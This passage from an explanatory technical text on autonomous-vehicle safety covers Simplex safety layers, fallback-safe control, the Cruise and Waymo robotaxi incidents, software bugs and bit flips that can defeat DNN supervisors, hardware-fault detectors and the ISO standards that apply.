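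where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car also has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² and receives a lidar measurement every half second, it can drive at up to about 23 m/s.

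Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. It has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that is nearby but not in its path.

### What Synergistic Simplex changes

Bansal and colleagues' *Synergistic Simplex* reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the safety layer and the planner exchange information. Before overriding an unsafe plan, the safety layer, which contains the lidar detector and the emergency response, can send the planner the location of the obstacle and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

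In the other direction, the safety layer uses the DNN's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to rely on unverified machine learning in this way, so Bansal and colleagues set out when it is acceptable. Their guarantee against collisions holds under these conditions:

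- The DNN may miss obstacles, but its lane estimates must be right.
- Lane detection and obstacle detection must be independent, meaning that neither uses the other's results.
- Obstacles must be stationary, although the guarantee also covers objects moving away from the car.
- The sensors and brakes must work, and the car must stay below the safe speed.

The safety layer must not use data from an earlier step that also feeds the obstacle detector, such as image processing, because a fault in that step could make the DNN miss an obstacle and give the safety layer wrong data at the same time.

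Two functions can still fail together even if neither uses the other's results. The DNN in the experiments, TransFuser++, works out both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, and heavy fog could affect both. Bansal and colleagues calculate what happens if lane and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let *f*₁ be the chance that wrong lane data directly causes a system failure, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that wrong lane data misleads the safety layer. The chance of a failure is then

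$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$$

With Perception Simplex, the chance of failure is *f*₁. If all three chances are 50%, the system fails in 62.5% of such cases with Synergistic Simplex, 50% with Perception Simplex and 75% with neither. Bansal and colleagues accept the higher risk of Synergistic Simplex over Perception Simplex in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops.

They measured the benefit in CARLA with a parked obstacle, in daylight and without traffic. To make the DNN miss the obstacle, they replayed driving commands they had recorded on an empty road. Each design drove ten times in each scenario:

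| | Collisions with obstacle in own lane | Routes completed with obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DNN alone** | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| **Perception Simplex** | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| **Synergistic Simplex** | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both Simplex designs avoided every collision, so the improvement is in availability rather than safety. Neither design completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because each run ended once the car stopped.

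TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake. The experiments did not test both kinds of communication together and did not include moving obstacles or wrong lane estimates.

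### Planning so that a safe response always exists

A fallback can be dangerous if the system is in the wrong place when the alarm comes. A delivery drone that lands after an alarm is safe over a field but not over a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller designed to keep a safe response available at all times.

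Sinha and colleagues' method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short series of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. At every step, the controller makes two plans that start with the same action. The normal plan pursues the task, and the fallback plan leads to a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the system can stay safe without the camera's DNN. If an alarm comes at the next step, the controller follows the fallback plan it made before the alarm.

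In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road, and its recovery set consisted of landing spots on either side. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found a plan for landing safely on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a landing spot only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road.

This guarantee requires an alarm no later than the first serious DNN error. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often a rule fails. They applied it to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's DNN had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the aircraft also had to taxi in other weather.

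The team recorded 100 runs in which the true position was known. For each run with a serious error, defined as more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position, they noted the anomaly score at the moment the error first occurred. Like SelfOracle, they used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder as the score. They then set the threshold so that it would have caught nearly all of these errors. If *n* of the recorded runs contain a serious error, the chance of missing one in a new run is at most

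$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the developers choose *δ*. With 50 such runs and a *δ* of 8%, for example, the limit is about 10%.

In 900 test runs, the share of missed errors stayed within the limit at every setting. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so stopping would have been worthwhile even if it had been quite risky itself.

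The limit applies only if conditions in use match those in the recorded runs. Developers also need recordings of serious errors, so the method does not cover kinds of weather missing from the recordings. After an alarm, the controller cannot return to normal operation, so an aircraft that stops because of a short shower stays stopped after the rain ends.

Gupta and colleagues' design has no such guarantee, because their aircraft does not check in advance that slowing down will be enough.

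### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

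| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| **0 s** | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| **1.78 s** | The car stops |
| **1.83 s** | The car starts to pull over |
| **Within 5 s** | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| **5.8 s** | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| **8.8 s** | The car stops for good |

The car detected the collision but responded incorrectly. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software selected a response based on the type of collision. In many cases the car was supposed to pull over, and in others to stay where it was. The software mistook this collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over.

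That choice depended on perception that had already failed. According to Koopman, the software judged the type of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. By then it was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of her. A location error made matters worse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car did not recognize that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

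The pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres. It ended early because the pedestrian's body made a wheel spin, which triggered a separate response to impaired movement. The car stopped without detecting that anyone was underneath.

Quick reactions matter before a collision, but this car had already stopped and had little reason to move again within a twentieth of a second. If it had waited a few seconds, the remote staff would have connected before it moved. In their video of the collision, they could see the pedestrian on the bonnet and hear the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval to move.

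Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions. It said a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. The update corrects the mistaken diagnosis, but the recall report does not mention newly requiring remote staff to approve any movement after a crash. A car that misjudged another unusual collision might still move before anyone had checked.

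Koopman also criticizes the industry's reliance on the "minimal risk condition", the state that the pull-over was meant to reach. Despite its name, this condition is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible or that the vehicle gets there safely.

### Waymo, December 2025

Cruise's car should have stayed still, but two years later Waymo's robotaxis caused problems by stopping during a power cut in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the robotaxis stopped before intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced other cars to swerve around them.

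Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for confirmation that its choice is safe. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Waymo acknowledges that these delays added to congestion.

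The handover to people failed because too many cars needed help at once. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask waits five minutes for an answer. A team large enough for ordinary days can fall far behind when one event affects the whole fleet.

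A stop that is reasonable for one car can block a street when dozens of cars do the same. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars before the rest could move, according to a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in stages. According to Mission Local (2025), the company announced the suspension shortly after 7 p.m. and said on Sunday afternoon that its cars were back on the roads.

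Waymo then began updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

If the cars send fewer requests for help, they will make more decisions without human input. The effect on safety depends on how many of the earlier requests prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published that number.

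## Software and hardware faults that a supervisor may not see

Supervisors and healing policies are programs, like the controller, the planner and the code that carries data between them. Any of these programs can contain bugs, and the computers that run them can fail.

### Failures after a correct prediction

Suppose a lane-keeping DNN correctly calculates that the front wheels should turn by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, for a bend. If the controller expects degrees, it turns the wheels by only 0.1 degrees and the car drives almost straight on. A supervisor between the DNN and the controller accepts the prediction because the mistake happens after the supervisor's check.

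A correct prediction can also arrive too late. If a backlog in the software delays it by half a second, the steering angle will be for a stretch of road the car has already passed. The delay does not change the uncertainty score, so the system has to compare each image's time stamp with the current time to catch stale data.

Delays are harder to notice when they affect only one sensor. The system may combine a new camera image with an old lidar measurement and place the same cyclist in two positions. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that connects driving hardware to simulated traffic and deliberately creates such faults. The rig delays the time stamps of sensor data, and an image delayed longer than the perception software tolerates counts as lost. The rig can also falsify a sensor's recorded position and angle, which has the same effect as knocking the sensor out of alignment.

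Planning can fail too, as it did in many of the simulated collisions that Wang and colleagues analyzed. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which describes a tool that generates test drives to find bugs, notes that a car may plan an unsuitable path if its map is out of date. The study found 17 bugs in the open-source driving system Autoware. It also traced one apparent steering problem to the CARLA simulator. Autoware kept steering further left as the car strayed from its path, but CARLA was not applying the commands properly. Developers who test only in simulation can mistake a simulator bug for a fault in the car.

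### How a bug can disable the supervisor

Computers use a special value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number always returns false.

Suppose a supervisor rejects a prediction if the uncertainty score is 0.35 or more. If a calculation goes wrong and the score becomes NaN, the test `score >= 0.35` is false, so the supervisor accepts the prediction. A supervisor that instead accepts a prediction only if the score is below 0.35 will reject it when the score is NaN.

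A wrong setting can make the supervisor accept everything. If someone enters the rejection threshold as a percentage, 35 instead of 0.35, a score based on softmax can never reach it. If the supervisor crashes, the controller may keep using the predictions because it has received no rejection.

Designers can guard against a supervisor crash by making the controller wait for a recent approval that carries the image's number. The controller then treats a missing approval as a rejection, so any supervisor crash interrupts the system. This check does not catch a wrong threshold, because a supervisor with a threshold of 35 still sends approvals. The system can detect that mistake by regularly sending the supervisor an input that it must reject, such as a blank image. Without such a test, a disabled supervisor is easy to overlook because it behaves like a working supervisor that monitors an error-free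 DNN.

### What developers found in real driving software

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 code changes in Autoware and Baidu Apollo and studied 499 bugs. It classified the bugs by 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 categories of affected components. The causes included mistakes in algorithms, data and memory use, and the symptoms included problems with the car's speed and path.

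Suvizi and Venkataramani (2025), in *Auto-Healer*, reproduce some of the counts by component:

| Component | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object detection** | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| **Multi-sensor fusion** | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| **Locating the car by lidar** | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| **Path planning** | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| **Data fusion** | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| **Object tracking** | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| **Trajectory prediction** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
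| **Control** | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These components account for 170 of the 499 bugs. Object detection has the most, but only 11% of the total. The counts cover mistakes in code, so even a bug in object detection need not involve a misprediction by the DNN.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarizes a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. About 31% were in the code that connects openpilot to different car models, and 26% were in planning or control. A supervisor that judges only the DNN's predictions would miss most bugs in either group.

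The counts do not measure how dangerous these bugs were. If a bug stops the program, developers may find it on the first day, but a bug that causes one crash in a million kilometres may stay in the code for years.

Software can also contribute to hardware damage. In January 2025, Tesla recalled about 239,000 vehicles in the United States because the car computer's circuit board could short-circuit and cut off the rear-view camera image. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists this as recall 25V-002. The remedy included a software update that changed how the computer powers up.

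### What a flipped bit does to a number

Some hardware faults are permanent, such as when a worn-out part of a chip always outputs 0. Others, called soft errors, change stored data without damaging the chip. Cosmic radiation is one cause of soft errors.

Soft errors are rare in any one device but add up across many. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, give a rate of about one error every three to four years for a modern graphics processor (GPU), a type of chip that runs many DNNs. They also expect tens of millions of cars to be moving in the European Union at any time. If ten million of those cars each had one such GPU, about 7,800 errors would occur each day.

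The effect of an error depends on which bit it changes. Many DNNs store each number in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign *s*, eight for the exponent *e* and 23 for the fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times (1+f) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

The number 0.5 has *s* = 0, *f* = 0 and *e* = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷. Other flips have much smaller effects:

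| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| **Sign bit** | −0.5 |
| **Top exponent bit** | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| **Second exponent bit** | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| **Last exponent bit** | 1 |
| **First fraction bit** | 0.75 |
| **Last fraction bit** | 0.50000006 |

A network's weights are the parameters by which it multiplies its inputs, and in a typical network most of them lie between −2 and 2. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number in that range, so flipping it almost always makes a weight enormous.

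### From a flipped bit to a crash, a wrong answer or nothing

Suppose 0.5 is a weight and its top exponent bit flips. The outcome depends on the input that the network multiplies by this weight:

- If the input is 0, the product is still 0 and the flip has no effect. Zeros are common because many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0.
- If the input is 0.5, the product is 8.5 × 10³⁷. This value swamps all the others in the layers that follow, and the network may choose the same class whatever the image shows. The system receives an ordinary-looking label and no error signal, which makes this a silent data corruption.
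- If the input is 3, the product is larger than 3.4 × 10³⁸, the highest number the format can hold, so the computer stores "infinity". A later step may subtract infinity from infinity, which gives NaN. The program may then crash, or a simple check for NaN can stop it.

A flip in the last fraction bit is almost always harmless. With an input of 3, it changes the product by less than 0.0000002, which could change the label only if the two highest logits were nearly equal.

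Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested three image classifiers by flipping one random bit in a weight. They used only images that the undamaged network had classified correctly. Between 1.8% and 2.4% of the answers became wrong without any error signal, and flips in the top exponent bit caused more than 99% of these errors. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so about 57% to 77% of the flips that hit it changed the answer. Flips in the fraction bits never changed the answer.

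A damaged weight can affect every image processed until the system reloads it. An error in an intermediate result affects only one image, but it can spread widely within that image. Cavagnero and colleagues report that a single particle strike can corrupt a whole line or block of values in a layer's output, so tests that flip only one bit may underestimate the harm.

### Do hardware faults make a car crash?

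In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested how hardware errors affect a simulated car. They ran NVIDIA's DriveAV system 800 times in each of three motorway scenarios, and in every run they flipped bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong steering, throttle or brake command without an error signal** | 1.9% | 46 |
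| **Software crash or hang** | 7.35% | 176 |
| **Safety violation** | 0% | 0 |

According to Jha and colleagues, the wrong commands did no harm for much the same reasons that many mispredictions are harmless, such as filtering and the quick arrival of a new command.

None of the silent errors caused a violation, but there were only about 46 of them, so the true share that would cause one could be as high as 6%. Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle crashes and hangs, which were four times as common as silent errors. They also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. These codes store extra bits with the data so that the computer can repair one flipped bit and detect two. The tests therefore did not include damaged weights, which could give wrong results for much longer.

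Random tests also rarely hit the worst moment. Jha and colleagues describe a car's safety margin as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one of their examples, a car on a motorway has a margin of 20 metres until another car changes lanes in front of it and reduces the margin to 2 metres. A fault that raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment leads to a crash.

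To find such moments, the team built a statistical model of how each value in the driving system affects the others, and used it to predict the margin after a fault without simulating every case. For Apollo, simulating all 98,400 combinations of 41 error types and 2,400 possible moments would have taken 615 days. The model selected 561 faults as critical in less than four hours. When the team simulated these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 moments.

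For the tests behind the 82% figure, Jha and colleagues chose the most dangerous moments and changed the software's values directly, for example by setting the brake command to its maximum. The figure is therefore not the chance that a bit flip causes a crash. The tests show that one wrong value can be enough to cause a crash, but not how often hardware produces such a value.

In tests with repeated errors, DriveAV coped better than Apollo when an obstacle disappeared from its data. DriveAV uses a separate DNN to detect free road, so it could still avoid the obstacle.

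Newer work covers some of the faults that Jha and colleagues left out. In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) permanently flipped bits in the weights of a small image classifier. About 2.2% of its answers became wrong, which is consistent with the results from Geissler and colleagues. *FaultGene* flips bits in both the CPU and the GPU while the driving software controls a simulated car, so the errors can affect what the car does next.

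### How hardware-fault detectors work

Range checks detect the enormous values that the most harmful bit flips produce. Geissler and colleagues ran each network on a large set of training images and recorded the highest and lowest values in each layer. In one network, the highest values ranged from 1 to 45, depending on the layer. At runtime, the system treats any value outside the layer's recorded range as a fault and replaces it. Replacing it with zero worked better overall than replacing it with the nearest allowed value.

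Cavagnero and colleagues built a similar limit into the network itself, with a version of ReLU that caps values at 6. They also injected faults during training so the network learned to give the right answer despite them. On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong answers caused by injected faults fell from 37.5% to 3.7%. The finished network was no slower, but training took about 70 minutes instead of 50.

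Range checks work poorly on networks that store numbers as 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so even a badly corrupted one often stays within the normal range. In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) found that range checks caught only 3% to 13% of the wrong answers that random faults caused in these networks.

DeepDyve instead runs a much smaller network alongside the main one. If the two agree, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the main network processes the image again and the system accepts the second answer, whatever it is. The extra computation, as a share of the main network's, is

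$$c + (1-q)$$

where *c* is the relative cost of the small network and *q* is the share of images on which the two agree. In an example from Li and colleagues, a checker with a cost of 5% that agrees on 92% of images adds 13%. A checker with a cost of only 1% that agrees on 80% adds 21%, because the main network has to repeat its work more often.

In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small network to detect faults from the main network's logits. In their example, a flipped bit makes a network misclassify a handwritten 5 as a 7. The logit for 6 is usually the lowest for a real 7, but here it is among the highest. ESupNNet learns such patterns from examples with and without injected faults, and developers don't have to change the main network.

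Auto-Healer duplicates the hardware so that two copies of a network process the same image, and it compares their results after each basic calculation. If the results differ, both copies recalculate from the last point where the results matched. If the results still differ, Auto-Healer treats the fault as permanent, switches to two spare copies and uses their data to repair the faulty copy.

Turco and colleagues add up the values in each layer's output and raise an alarm if the sum is far above normal. This caught 98.6% of the wrong answers. If the sums look normal but the two highest logits are close together, the system runs a few stored test images with known answers. A wrong answer to any of them reveals a fault.

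### What the detectors cost

| Detector | Tested on | Result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range check, replacing with zero** | Three classifiers, 32-bit numbers | Cuts silent errors by a factor of more than 38 | Three extra operations per check, no comparable timings |
| **DeepDyve** | Four image tasks, 8-bit numbers | Catches 76% to 95% of wrong answers | 2.6% to 37% more computation |
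| **ESupNNet** | Five classifiers, 16-bit faults | Catches 91% to 95% of wrong answers | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters |
| **Auto-Healer** | One very small classifier | Corrected the faults in every scenario tested | Power up from 5.0 W to between 5.5 and 5.8 W, and over five times as many logic units |
| **Turco and colleagues, five test images** | One small classifier, 32-bit numbers | Catches 99.6% of wrong answers | About 28% more computation |

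The percentages are not directly comparable because each team injected different faults into different networks.

How much computation DeepDyve adds depends strongly on the task. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, it caught 95% of wrong answers with 2.6% more computation. For pictures from 200 classes, it caught 83% and needed 37% more computation because its small network often disagreed with the main one. Li and colleagues' summary figure of a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation therefore overstates DeepDyve's performance on some tasks.

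DeepDyve also assumes that the fault is gone by the time the main network runs again. If a weight in memory is still damaged, the network may repeat the wrong answer and the system will accept it. Reloading the weights from a protected copy before the second run would reduce this risk.

ESupNNet is small, but it raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of answers that were still right. At 20 images per second, those rates would mean about 1,900 to 8,600 false alarms an hour. If a chip has one soft error in several years, practically every alarm will be false. Stopping the car each time would be useless. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest the much milder response of reloading the parameters and processing the image again, which takes a fraction of a second if the hardware is fast enough.

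Auto-Healer repaired faults in 40 to 120 nanoseconds, a tiny fraction of the 0.95 milliseconds its network takes to process an image. Suvizi and Venkataramani call the overhead minimal, partly because the whole design used less than 2% of a large programmable chip. But the number of basic logic units rose from 8,894 to 48,384. If the overhead grew in proportion for a perception network with millions of parameters, it would be a serious obstacle.

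Suvizi and Venkataramani also use the bug counts from Garcia and colleagues as evidence that perception is especially prone to faults. Those counts cover programming mistakes and do not measure how often radiation or ageing damages a chip. Two identical copies of a buggy program would give the same wrong result, so Auto-Healer would not detect it.

### Which hardware faults an uncertainty score could catch

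Developers who already have a supervisor may not need a separate detector for every fault. Whether an uncertainty score can help depends on how the fault changes the network's values.

A softmax score may miss the faults that cause the most wrong answers. If an enormous value reaches the last layer, one logit is far above the others and softmax gives its class a probability of 1. The uncertainty score is then 0, so the supervisor accepts the prediction.

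Dropout does not solve this, because all its runs use the same damaged weight. They would disagree only if some runs switched off the affected part of the network. An ensemble is better protected, since each member has its own weights. Suppose four members give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.1, while a damaged fifth member gives "car" a probability of 1. The average for "pedestrian" is still 0.72, so the ensemble gives the right answer, and the disagreement raises its uncertainty score.

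A score that measures distance from the training data would rise sharply if the enormous value reached the layer used to compute the score. SelfOracle would not detect the value, because it checks only the camera image.

Softmax scores are more useful for small errors that change a close decision. Turco and colleagues found that the wrong answers their first check missed occurred when the two highest logits were close, which is also when a softmax score is high. By setting a limit on the gap between these logits, they selected 5.5% of images, including about two thirds of those on which a fault could cause a wrong answer.

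Such errors make up only 1.4% of the wrong answers, but many different faults can cause them. The check on layer sums caught over 98% of wrong answers but only 17% of the faults that could produce one. A flip in the top exponent bit can make the answer wrong for most images. Most other harmful flips affect only a few images, so they can stay in memory for a long time before causing a visible mistake.

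A supervisor can catch some hardware faults, but protections against hardware faults don't catch the network's own errors. DeepDyve, Auto-Healer and range checks detect departures from what the undamaged network would do. If an undamaged network misses a pedestrian in fog, a second run or an identical copy will give the same wrong answer, so comparing the outputs won't reveal the error. A system that must guard against both kinds of error therefore needs both a supervisor and protection against hardware faults.

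### When the network and its supervisor share a part

A supervisor may have the same statistical weaknesses as its network, and it may also depend on the same computer, camera or power supply. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several components. In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure causes another's. For example, a DNN program that uses up all the computer's memory can stop the supervisor from running.

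Even a small shared risk can greatly reduce the protection that a second component adds. Suppose the network's computer and the supervisor's computer each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If 1% of these failures come from a shared power supply that stops both, the chance is at least 1 in a million, about 100 times as high.

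If the DNN and the supervisor use the same camera, a camera fault can cause errors in both without stopping either. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image of an empty road, the DNN's prediction is correct for that image. The supervisor accepts the prediction because the image looks ordinary and the prediction fits it. A timestamp check may also miss the fault if the camera software puts a new time on each copy. Another sensor could detect that the road is no longer empty.

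Separate processors, power supplies and sensors reduce these risks but add cost, weight and energy use. Designers can also separate components in time. Suvizi and Venkataramani describe a method common in cars, in which one processor core runs a fixed number of steps behind another. A brief electrical disturbance then hits the two cores at different points in the calculation, so it is less likely to cause the same error in both.

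IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires designers to address shared failures. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how the standard's 2010 edition applies to a machine-learning component with a safety monitor. The component and the monitor must be sufficiently independent. Designers have to work out how each could fail and what would follow, looking for common-cause and cascading failures, and then remove the causes.

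Developers can sometimes treat the machine-learning component as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet the safety level originally required of that component. This is a problem for supervisors that are neural networks, such as SelfOracle and ESupNNet. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that machine learning cannot directly meet the requirements of safety standards, partly because its output can be wrong even after a flawless development process. A neural network used as a monitor would have the same problem. A simple monitor, such as a lidar check based on geometry, is easier to justify.

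### Malfunction or insufficient performance?

Standards for road vehicles treat a broken system differently from one that works as built but is not good enough. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system's specification or performance is insufficient.

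| Event | Cause | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A flipped bit makes the DNN miss a pedestrian** | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| **The controller reads radians as degrees** | Software fault | ISO 26262 |
| **An undamaged DNN misses a pedestrian in fog** | Insufficient performance | ISO 21448 |
| **The supervisor accepts that error because the score is low** | Insufficient performance | ISO 21448 |
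| **The supervisor accepts it because the score is NaN** | Software fault | ISO 26262 |

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It also covers issues specific to machine learning, such as the quality of training data. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

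The two categories need different remedies. Better training data may help a DNN that misses pedestrians in fog, while error-correcting memory protects stored weights from corruption.

The same crash can fit either category, because a missed pedestrian looks the same from outside whatever the cause. If the car recorded its sensor data, investigators can replay it through the same software on an undamaged computer. If the DNN now detects the pedestrian, a hardware or timing fault is more likely. If it misses the pedestrian again, the cause is probably the DNN's performance or a software bug. A soft error may leave no other trace, because restarting the computer reloads the weights and removes the flipped bit.
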